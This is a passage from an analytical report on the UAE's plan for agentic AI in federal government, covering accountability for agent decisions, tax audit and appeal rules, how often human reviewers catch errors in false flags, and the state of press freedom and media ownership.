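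On that definition, the UAE could probably meet its target for services even if ministries redesign very little. Mira could find the right service and gather the documents, and officials could process the application as they do now. This resembles the last row of the table, in which agents cover every service but do a quarter of the work. Applicants would benefit, but few people would call this a government that runs on AI.

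Agents are much less likely to be doing half of the federal government's work by April 2028. They would have to take over many of the later steps, including some decisions, and Roushdy expects concerns about trust and accountability to limit how far they can do so in complex cases. Ministries would also have to finish much of the redesign that Ranjan describes, and in November 2026 the government was still signing up suppliers for the platform. The stricter goal is still possible, because if simple renewals make up most of the requests that federal bodies receive, agents could complete a large share of the work without handling complex cases.

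The number of people who use Mira won't show whether it works well, either. The Cabinet has made it the "unified and exclusive" platform for federal services, according to a Sky News Arabia headline (2026). If people have no other way to apply, usage will be high even if they dislike it. Better evidence would be the share of requests that Mira completes correctly without an official having to redo the work.

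## Who decides, and who answers for an agent's mistake

The Indian magazine The Week describes a UAE government in which agents get more freedom to carry out and coordinate work, while officials stay in control by setting priorities, writing the rules and using their judgement on "consequential matters". Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, in their Project Syndicate commentary, describe a government whose software decides without human intervention. They were writing in April about the two-year target, and The Week after the May launch, but the dates explain only part of the disagreement.

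### "Autonomous" and "authorised"

The April Cabinet statement refers to both "autonomous execution and decision-making" and AI that would "support decisions". Dubai Media Office repeated both ideas in its account of the 12 May progress meeting. It also reported that AI minister Omar Al Olama spoke of systems capable of "independent thinking, planning, and execution" at the 20 May retreat. By June, Al Gergawi was telling government staff that AI is meant to enhance human capabilities (Virgin Radio Dubai, 2026).

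The best-known phrase in favour of human control, "human leads, AI enables", dates from 9 August and appears in Aletihad's *UAE federal government officials attend agentic AI conversion workshop* (2026). A fuller account, Al Jundi's *Strategic Government Workstream Enhances Readiness to Deploy Agentic AI and Support Decision-Making*, presents it as the most important of several guiding principles that participants discussed, which also included sharing knowledge and avoiding duplicated work. The principle suits the strategic work that the workshop covered, because an official who drafts policy with an agent's help is plainly leading. It gives much less guidance to a licensing office deciding whether its agent may reject an applicant.

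Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026) suggests that using agents in executive decision-making "may well test" the principle. It still describes the federal aim as executing decisions in real time without human intervention.

The UAE Government's guidance page of 2 September sounds more cautious, with its references to "authorised tasks" and human support "when needed". But the sentence about authorised tasks also describes AI systems that "make decisions", so the strongest wording from April was still in use four months later. It is also unclear who judges when a person is needed. An applicant who can ask for an official at any point is much better protected than one who relies on the agent to detect that it needs help, because an agent that has confidently misread her documents will not request it.

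As far as the documents show, the government changed its emphasis but not its policy. It has not withdrawn the April wording, and none of these texts lists decisions that only a person may make. The strongest evidence of a real change is the August design guide for federal bodies, under which an agent asks for the applicant's consent before acting and passes unusual cases to an official. An authority can build both steps into a service, but neither determines who may refuse an application.

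The government may have stricter internal rules. Al Olama's part of the project includes approved AI guidelines and procedures for adopting AI assistants, according to Aletihad. The August workshop covered ways of classifying tasks. One category could easily be decisions that need a person, but public accounts of the workshop don't list the categories.

### Sorting decisions by who makes them

Manish Ranjan, the IDC analyst, told Computer Weekly that governments should sort decisions into those they can fully automate, those that require human review, and those that people must lead. He calls this "human-in-the-loop by design". A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect.

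The trader's import permit shows why the sorting has to apply to individual decisions rather than whole services. An authority might let an agent renew her permit automatically if nothing has changed since last year, but want an official to confirm the agent's recommendation on her first application. If a shipment made people ill, it might leave the decision to revoke her permit entirely to officials, with the agent only gathering the file. A ministry that labelled the whole service "automated" or "reviewed" would misclassify some of these decisions.

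Ranjan also worries about bias in a population that speaks many languages, and wants governments to keep auditing their models after launch, not just test them beforehand. An agent might pass its tests on Arabic and English documents and then reject documents translated from Tagalog or Malayalam more often. Officials would notice only if they compared rejections by original language.

Others would require human involvement based on the subject of the decision. Debo Zhang, who runs the phone maker HONOR in the Gulf, would require a human in the loop for any "high-stakes transaction" involving payments, legal rights or sensitive personal data, according to Alzaabi (2026), in *Cybersecurity, oversight and skills key as UAE advances AI ambitions, say experts*. Nearly every government service involves at least one of these, so the rule would depend on what counts as high stakes. The participants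 in the ORF Middle East roundtable offered a more practical test based on whether the decision is repetitive, easy to reverse and limited in its consequences. Their recommendations name taxation, immigration, healthcare and welfare among the areas that need strong human oversight and accessible appeals. The government has started with two of these areas, since tax auditing was one of the first four agents and residency is due to be one of the first services on Mira.

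### A named owner

In Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*, Aben Pagar of the consultancy Konexo argues that every AI system needs a "clearly designated owner" who is responsible for its performance, risks and compliance for as long as it is in use. He also argues that decisions influenced by AI should be explainable and, where necessary, open to challenge. He thinks Gulf governments have written good frameworks but are still working out how to apply them day to day.

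The UAE's May framework partly addresses accountability by putting a minister or head of entity in charge of each federal body's team. The Week treats this as a way of assigning responsibility, but Dubai Media Office's list of the team's duties does not include answering for a wrong decision. A minister with dozens of agents can't be an owner in Pagar's sense, because an owner must know each system well enough to spot when it starts to fail and have the authority to switch it off.

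FedAI, the shared platform, complicates ownership further. If one ministry builds a document-checking agent and nine other bodies adopt it, the ministry can fix the agent, but the body that used it has to explain the result to the applicant. Both need an owner for the agent and an agreement about who tells whom when something breaks. The roundtable participants wanted governments to settle such questions before deployment, since the developer, the company that integrated the system, the agency and the individual official could each plausibly be liable. They also asked for logs of every AI-enabled decision, independent certification and a "kill switch".

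Nasser Ali Khasawneh of the law firm Eversheds Sutherland expects the UAE to keep and expand "risk-based implementation models", with clearer expectations about how controls apply in practice. Under such a model, the tax auditing agent would be subject to stricter checks than a search tool at a service desk. This is sensible, but the result depends on who rates the risk, and a ministry under pressure to adopt agents quickly has a reason to rate its own as low-risk. Khasawneh and Pagar are not fully independent, because Konexo is part of Eversheds Sutherland and both sell advice on this subject.

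The Cabinet approved the drafting of a federal law on AI in healthcare on the same day it approved the May framework. The law will cover legal liability and patients' rights. The Cabinet announced nothing similar for permits, pensions or taxes.

### Where the tax auditing agent could fit

Taxation is a specific case on which to test the general arguments, because it already has detailed rules about who may do what. The government has not published which records the tax auditing agent reads, what it may flag or what happens after it does.

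The Federal Tax Authority has plenty of data to give the agent. It holds companies' registrations, value added tax (VAT) returns and corporate tax returns, and is connecting its systems to those of other bodies, according to maktoum.ae. Electronic invoicing will add details of individual sales. The authority was already using AI before the agent's launch. Its staff have had FTAGPT, a chatbot that answers questions about tax law, since October 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's FTA launches AI tools to simplify tax filing, support taxpayers* (2025). In Gulf News' *Smart kiosks, digital invoices cut processing times in UAE's evolving tax ecosystem*, the authority's director general, Abdulaziz Al Mulla, mentions data analysis and risk assessment among the authority's uses of AI, but the article doesn't mention the new agent.

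*From VAT to Corporate Tax* (2025), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, gives an example of what such a system might look for. A company reports AED 120 million of taxable supplies in its VAT return but only AED 100 million of revenue in its corporate tax return. The consultancy expects the authority to flag the gap and ask for an explanation. The company might have an innocent one, such as the sale of a warehouse for AED 20 million, which counts as a supply for VAT but isn't income from its ordinary trade. An agent can detect the mismatch quickly, but it may need to ask the company or look at the sale contract to find the cause.

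The tax authority may also share taxpayers' information with other government bodies. Since 1 April 2026 it has been able to do so only under an agreement that protects confidentiality and specifies who may see the data and how they may use it, according to ElBaghdady (2026), in *The 2026 Amendments To Cabinet Decision No. 74 Of 2023*. This limits what the authority can share, but companies can't learn from it what the authority's own agent may read.

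### Who opens an audit

By law, the power to open an audit belongs to the authority as a whole. The executive regulation, the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Cabinet Decision No 74 of 2023* (2023), requires the authority to consider beforehand whether the audit is necessary to protect the tax system, how far the person is responsible for complying with the law, how much tax it expects to collect, and how much work the audit will create for both sides. Under the same regulation, the decision to audit is at the authority's "sole discretion" and nobody may challenge it.

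An agent could use a company's records to estimate the expected revenue. It would have more trouble judging the burden on a small firm whose only bookkeeper is on leave. The regulation doesn't require a named official to weigh revenue against burden, so the authority could probably let an agent draw up the list of companies to audit, or even make the final choice, without violating the text of the rules. The authority has not disclosed whether it does this.

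The law is firmer about the audit itself. The UAE Ministry of Finance's *Federal Decree-Law No. 28 of 2022* (2022) defines a tax auditor as an employee of the authority, which on any ordinary reading excludes software. An auditor needs prior written consent from the director general, or someone acting for him, to enter a business without notice and close it for up to 72 hours. To enter a home, the auditor also needs a permit from the public prosecution. UAE tax law therefore placed its most intrusive step in Ranjan's human-led class years before the agent existed.

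Normally the company gets at least ten business days' notice. The notice must set out the consequences of obstructing the auditor, but the regulation does not require the authority to say why it chose the company or whether software suggested the choice. That falls short of the standard Al Roumi set in January that citizens must know when and how AI is used.

The company learns more once the audit ends. The authority must notify it of the results within ten business days, and the company then has 20 business days to request the documents and data behind the tax bill. But the authority may withhold anything that would reveal its internal correspondence or decisions. It is unclear whether this exception covers an agent's risk score, though an authority could argue that it does. Any assessment, the formal decision on how much tax is due, must include reasons, so the company can find out why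 the authority thinks it owes money, but it may never learn why it was chosen for an audit.

This matters most to a company that owes nothing. It may spend weeks producing records, and the auditor may seize originals it needs for business. It will have no assessment to appeal, and it cannot challenge the decision that caused the trouble.

A company that has made a tax mistake can lose money as soon as an audit notice arrives. Alvarez & Marsal calculate the penalties on AED 100,000 of unpaid corporate tax under the rules in force since 14 April 2026. A company that reports the error itself after six months pays AED 6,000, compared with AED 21,000 if the authority finds it in an audit at the same point. A faster agent would give companies less time to find their own mistakes, which may help tax collection but makes the choice of whom to audit more consequential.

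### Contesting an assessment

The appeal rules predate the agent. The law changed in January 2026, but Habib Al Mulla and Partners' *Legal Analysis Of Federal Decree-Law No. 17 Of 2025* (2025) does not list the articles on appeals among those amended. The April revisions to the regulation did not change its rules on opening audits and reporting their results.

| Step | Who decides | Time allowed for a decision | Payment required first |
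|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the assessment (optional) | Tax authority | 40 business days, plus up to 20 | None |
| Reconsideration | Tax authority | 40 business days, plus up to 20 | None |
| Objection | Tax Disputes Resolution Committee | 20 business days, plus up to 60 | All the tax |
| Appeal | Federal court | No limit in the tax law | All the tax and at least half the penalties |

The taxpayer has 40 business days to start each step, and the Cabinet can change the amounts payable. A member of the judiciary chairs the committee and sits with two tax experts, so this is the first stage at which someone outside the authority looks at the case.

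These rules assign responsibility more clearly than most of the commentary does. The law defines an assessment as a decision by the authority, so the authority has to defend it, whether an auditor or an agent worked out the amount. The taxpayer only has to show that the bill is wrong, without proving that the software malfunctioned or finding out which company supplied it.

Challenging a tax bill can be slow and expensive. Suppose an agent misreads a trader's invoices and a busy auditor uses its result to bill her AED 40,000. If the trader goes straight to reconsideration and then to the committee, the two stages may take a total of 14 weeks to decide and notify her, or 30 weeks with extensions, not counting her preparation time. She must pay the full AED 40,000 before the committee will hear her. If it rules against her, she can't go to court, because its decision is final when the tax and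 penalties together come to AED 100,000 or less. As in the foreign benefit scandals, she bears the cost of the wrong bill until somebody corrects it.

The appeal route meets Pagar's condition that people can challenge decisions, but it is a poor substitute for getting them right the first time. Whether the authority gets them right depends heavily on what its auditors do with the agent's flags.

### Why most flags could be wrong

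The government has published no error rates for its agent, so the figures in this example are invented. An agent checks 100,000 tax returns, of which 2,000 contain a serious error. It catches 90% of those 2,000 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns with an error | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Correct returns | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

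The agent has classified almost 95% of the returns correctly, but it wrongly flagged 4,900 of the 6,700 returns it flagged, or 73%. Correct returns outnumber bad ones by 49 to one, so flagging even a small share of them by mistake produces more flags than catching the bad ones does.

The same agent would look much better if the authority used it only on a group of companies in which 20% of returns were wrong. In a batch of 100,000 returns, it would produce 18,000 correct flags and 4,000 false ones, so 82% of its flags would be right. A test on known problem cases can therefore make an agent seem far more reliable than it will be when the authority uses it on everyone.

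The agent is still useful, because finding 1,800 errors in 6,700 flagged files is far easier than finding 2,000 in 100,000. But a flag is only a reason to check a file, and an authority that treated every flag as a confirmed error would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

### What a hurried reviewer does

A careful auditor might need half an hour to clear up each flag, perhaps by finding the warehouse sale behind a mismatch. At that rate, 6,700 files would take 3,350 hours, or about a month's work for 21 auditors. At three minutes a file, two auditors could finish in the same time, and the authority could still truthfully say that a person had reviewed every case. Three minutes is enough to confirm that the two figures differ, but probably not to find out why.

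Research on people who work with automated advice suggests that giving reviewers more time may not be enough. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses appeared in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination did better when people alone were more accurate than the AI. Experienced auditors, who know why honest accounts sometimes look odd, may therefore be more useful as reviewers than new recruits. The experiments predate the models of 2026, but better models would not necessarily make the reviewers more useful.

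Better AI might even make the people who check its work lazier. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) asked 181 professional recruiters to assess job applications with the help of AI. Recruiters given a better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those given a worse one.

However, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and did not find that they deferred to an algorithm more than to a human expert. The test took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, though, which had given Dutch officials unusually good reason to distrust algorithms. Officials whose promotions depend on mastering AI may be less sceptical.

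False alarms can also push auditors the other way. An auditor who has opened ten files and found seven in order may start to dismiss flags without looking, and some of the 1,800 real errors will then get through. Checking the flagged files carefully also won't catch the 200 bad returns that the agent missed, because nobody will open them. To find any of those, the authority would have to check a random sample of the other 93,300 returns, and a sample of 1,000 would turn up only about two.

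Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He would require an agency to show evidence, before adopting an algorithm, that its reviewers can catch the algorithm's errors. That is a tougher requirement than "human leads, AI enables", and the tax authority could meet it fairly cheaply. In the invented example, auditors who upheld 90% of the flags would be confirming at least 4,230 false ones, so a high rate of agreement with the agent would be a warning sign. The authority could also mix some returns it knows to be correct into the flagged files and count how many its auditors send on for audit.

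## How the UAE's political system affects the plan and its coverage

Hereditary rulers govern the UAE, and no opposition party can delay a Cabinet decision or campaign against one that goes wrong. In discussing AI, some analysts see this concentration of power as the reason the government can act so quickly, while others see it as a reason its mistakes might go uncorrected. The political system also affects the local press, which published much of the favourable coverage.

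### Quick starts and late corrections

Ray, Pan and Brens (2026) credit the UAE with "institutional agility" in *The new playbook for AI leadership*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Their examples include the country's early appointment of an AI minister, its chief AI officers, now more than fifty, and national plans that don't depend on elections or annual budgets. They score the UAE 17.5 out of 25 for AI readiness, in the second-highest of their five bands, but give it only a middling score for governance, partly because the same agility "reduces opportunities for public deliberation or independent oversight". The report came out on 7 May, between the April announcement and the May launch, and assesses UAE AI policy as a whole, not the two-year target.

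Axios was blunter in its July article about Abu Dhabi's TAMM app, describing an "all-powerful royal family" that controls government and business and can impose changes on society that a democracy couldn't. This exaggerates how unified the country is, since each of the seven emirates has its own ruling family.

It also underestimates how fast democracies can move, as Australia did with Robodebt. In the foreign benefit scandals, independent institutions made more difference after the systems had done harm. An Australian royal commission, a Dutch parliamentary inquiry and a federal court in Idaho each exposed what had gone wrong.

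In a single sentence of its report on the April target, The Decoder warned that error-prone AI systems would get "little oversight" in the UAE because the country has no democratic checks and restricts the press. It added that government use of AI also poses risks in the United States.

The UAE's concentrated power could also help it correct mistakes quickly, but only if the prime minister hears about them. If he learned that an agent was refusing valid import permits, he could presumably have it switched off the same day. Idaho, by contrast, still had no fair replacement for its budget tool eight years after a court ruled against the tool. But the prime minister judges his ministers on adopting AI, which gives them a reason not to tell him about problems. Ray and colleagues recommend that the government consult industry and civil society and strengthen independent oversight, which would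 give him other ways to find out.

### Police surveillance and the federal agents

The UAE's police already use AI to watch public places on a large scale. Oyoon, a Dubai Police system, recognises faces, analyses behaviour and tracks vehicles, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Arab Emirates* (2026), an entry in a guide to AI in criminal justice. In 2018 the force had more than 5,000 AI-powered cameras, which helped it arrest 319 wanted people. Abu Dhabi's Falcon Eye monitors the city with thousands of cameras, mostly for traffic offences and threats to national security. The authorities also plan to use AI to predict crimes, with prosecutors helping design the algorithms.

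Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* adds that Oyoon gets some of its video through partnerships with malls and hotel chains, and that the Gulf states' ethical frameworks for AI exempt security uses.

According to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: United Arab Emirates* (2026), the authorities enforce a "zero-tolerance policy toward government criticism" through invasive monitoring at home and abroad. In March 2025 a court upheld the convictions of 53 rights defenders and dissidents, 43 of whom are serving life sentences. One of the 53, Ahmed Mansoor, belongs to a Human Rights Watch advisory committee and received 15 years. Arab Center Washington DC reports that the evidence against him came from his emails and WhatsApp messages with groups such as Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International.

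This is strong evidence about how the state treats its critics, but not about the four agents launched in May. Oyoon and Falcon Eye operate in individual emirates, while the agents are federal office tools. The Oxford entry dates from March 2026 and the Human Rights Watch report covers 2025, so neither is a reaction to the programme. Arab Center Washington DC doesn't discuss the federal agents either.

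Police and civilian systems could still become connected. Abu Dhabi Police has agreed to develop and deploy policing tools, including AI agents, with Presight, and the same company has helped train federal staff since November. A company can keep two customers' records apart, so a shared supplier doesn't have to mean shared data. The Cabinet's collect-once policy, which covers local as well as federal bodies, is more likely to connect the systems. The government has not explained whether those local bodies include police forces.

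The question will matter more once people use Mira, the federal concierge, for things like residency and healthcare, because a log of someone's requests could reveal a lot about their life. Users would need to know which authorities can search that log and whether the police need a judge's permission.

The UAE's data protection law also has a gap that would matter even if the police never saw a permit application. The law gives people the right to object when software alone makes a decision that has legal effects or otherwise harms them, and the right to information about such decisions. But the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice explains that it covers only private organisations and excludes government data. The trader could therefore use it to object if a bank's software refused her a loan, but not if a ministry's agent refused her import permit.

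She may have other ways to appeal, as taxpayers do. The government's 2022 ethics guidelines would also support her because they leave the final decision to people, "with AI in an assisting role", but they are voluntary.

### Who owns the newspapers

The National belongs to International Media Investments (IMI), which bought it from Abu Dhabi's government, according to Arab News' *Man City owner buys The National newspaper* (2016). IMI's parent company is an investment vehicle that Sheikh Mansour controls, according to *International Media Investments (IMI)* by State Media Monitor, a project that tracks state control of the media. Sheikh Mansour also oversees the federal AI project, which The National praised in an editorial and covered in a feature on 29 May. The feature doesn't mention his connection to the newspaper.

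State Media Monitor found no public record of formal government instructions to IMI's editors, but it did find that The National avoids sensitive subjects, particularly the country's leaders and how they govern. The paper has little reason to avoid covering faster permits, but it might avoid the question of who is responsible when a permit is wrongly refused.

The Abu Dhabi government owns Aletihad's publisher, Abu Dhabi Media Network, according to State Media Monitor's *UAE*. The Abu Dhabi government is separate from the federal government, but Abu Dhabi's ruler is also the UAE's president, and the plan was announced under his directives.

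Gulf News and Khaleej Times have long had private publishers, Al Nisr Publishing and the Galadari group respectively. Neither newspaper is among the seven main state-linked media organisations that State Media Monitor lists for the UAE. But private ownership doesn't necessarily make a newspaper more critical of the government. *United Arab Emirates*, a country report on journalism by Darwish and Almansoori, says that national outlets have long adapted their editorial policies to support the government's development aims. These outlets include media companies in the free zones, business districts that offer foreign firms special terms.

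### Fines for "disrespecting" state policy

The current media law took effect in December 2023 and covers social media as well as newspapers and broadcasters, according to *Media Law and Advertising Standards in the UAE*, a guide by the law firm Al Tamimi. *Cabinet Resolution No. (42) of 2025* sets fines at four levels of severity. The table gives the lowest and highest fines for some of the violations.

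| Violation | Lowest level (AED) | Highest level (AED) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrespecting religious beliefs | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Disrespecting the system of governance or state institutions | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Disrespecting the state's domestic or foreign policies | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Publishing false news | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Spreading rumours or misleading information | 10,000 | 80,000 |
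| Failing to choose "appropriate persons" as guests or contributors | 5,000 | 50,000 |

The authorities can double a fine if the offender repeats the violation within a year. Anyone they fine has 15 days to file a grievance with the body responsible, and if that body doesn't respond within another 15 days, the grievance fails.

The two-year target is a domestic policy, so the third row could apply to an article about it. The resolution doesn't define when criticism becomes disrespect. A columnist in Dubai could probably predict that ministries would miss the deadline without being penalized, but wouldn't know whether it was safe to call the plan "reckless", as Ramos and Stojmenova Duh did for Project Syndicate. Under the last row, editors could also be fined for their choice of guest.

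The National Media Authority took over enforcement on 1 January 2026. Under the UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (11) of 2025* (2025), it reports to the Cabinet, which also adopted the AI target. The authority's duties include unifying the state's media message, monitoring published content and accrediting foreign correspondents. The president issued the decree on a proposal from the chairman of the Presidential Court, the post Sheikh Mansour holds. Sheikh Mansour therefore has a role in the AI project, in the ownership of a newspaper that covers it, and in the creation of that newspaper's regulator.

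People can also face criminal charges for what they publish. The cybercrime law allows jail and fines of up to AED 500,000 for online insults and defamation, according to Emirates 24|7's *UAE warns online insults and defamation can lead to fines* (2026). In August the authorities used the media law against a resident who had said she couldn't find suitable Emirati women for a photo shoot, according to The National's *UAE takes action against resident for offensive statements about Emirati women* (2026).

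The government announced its AI target during an even tighter period for the press. War with Iran had begun on 28 February, and the UAE's attorney-general banned people from posting images or information about the strikes, according to *Censored war* by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders. Abu Dhabi police had arrested 375 people by 8 April on suspicion of sharing misleading information, according to a report in The National cited in the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Criminalizing Truth* (2026). A response in Semafor's *Gulf media crackdown sanitizes images of the war* defended such restrictions as standard practice when security is a concern. The arrests were unrelated to AI, but a reporter deciding two weeks later how hard to question a ministry would have known about them.

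Reporters Without Borders ranks the UAE 158th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2026, up from 164th in 2025, according to State Media Monitor. The country's score rose from 26.91 to 30.86, but it remains in the "very serious" category. The organisation noted that repression had intensified in 2026 because of the war, so the higher rank is weak evidence that reporters had more freedom when the AI plan appeared.

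### The twelve experts

The National quotes seven people in its 29 May feature. Mark Daley and Xavier Fresquet are academics. The other five work in business: Amr Kamel of Microsoft UAE, Thomas Pramotedham of Presight, Raymond Khoury of Arthur D Little, Nikhil D'Souza of Nathan & Nathan, and Zubin Mistry, a film producer who discusses creativity rather than government.

Ibrahim quotes five people in Aletihad. Four work for the consultancies Mercer, Oliver Wyman and MAST, and the software company WebEngage. The fifth is Vasudha Khandeparkar, the AI and data specialist. Lisa Lyons of Mercer argues for concentrated power in business terms, saying that the UAE can align its policies, workforce and services faster than many larger governments.

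None of the twelve opposes the target, but several attach conditions to their support. Khoury wants legal guidelines, Khandeparkar wants human oversight, and D'Souza warns against relying on automation where people need empathy. So the local press prints reservations about how to introduce agents, at least from people who broadly support the idea.

Nobody in either article speaks as a federal employee or as someone whose application the government wrongly refused. According to Human Rights Watch, the UAE bans trade unions, so reporters had no union to ask what the plan would mean for the 80,000 federal staff. Human Rights Watch also says official repression has dismantled independent civil society, which leaves few organisations that could speak for applicants.

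But the political system can't explain all of the thin sourcing. Knutsson's column for Fox News, an American outlet, named no critics or supporters. Technology journalism also commonly relies on business sources. Computer Weekly, a British publication, asked two industry specialists about the target, and both were more sceptical than most of the twelve, so a person's employer is a poor guide to what they will say.

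### What an interested source can establish

Microsoft and Presight both gained roles in the federal programme in November. Their executives had a reason to praise it in May, but that doesn't make their claims false. Kamel's suggestion that software should spot missing documents before an applicant submits a form would be sensible whoever made it. An official could test it by giving the software 500 old applications with documents known to be missing and counting how many of the missing documents it identifies.

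Outsiders can't check Presight's claim to process two million government decisions a day in the same way. The company runs the software, so it is probably the best source for the number, but the authorities that use the system would have to confirm it.

The twelve experts' views also can't show what experts in general think. Reporters choose whom to call, and those looking for people who know about government AI will find many who sell it. The experts' agreement would be stronger evidence if the newspapers had chosen them at random or had looked for people who disagreed.

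Google paid for the report by Ray and colleagues, and Google Cloud later became a partner in the UAE's federal AI platform. The UAE Embassy in Washington also supports other work by the Atlantic Council centre that published the report. Ray and colleagues still criticise the UAE for weak oversight and unenforced ethical guidelines. These criticisms deserve extra weight because Google and the embassy had little reason to want them. The report's praise for the UAE's agility may be right, but readers have more reason to check it against other evidence.

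### If no bad news appears

Local newspapers are useful for learning what the government has announced, because officials give them dates, figures and quotations, but they are much less useful for finding out whether an agent has failed.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that Mira will make serious mistakes in its first year, and that journalists never report mistakes that didn't happen. In a country with an open press, where journalists would find and report serious mistakes 80% of the time, a year without such a report would lower the chance that Mira had made any to about 17%. In a country where journalists would report them only 10% of the time, a year without a report would lower the chance only to about 47%, so readers would learn almost nothing from the lack of bad news.

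A critical report would be much stronger evidence. If The National reported that an agent had wrongly refused thousands of visa renewals, readers would have good reason to believe it, because the newspaper would have had a strong incentive not to publish the story.
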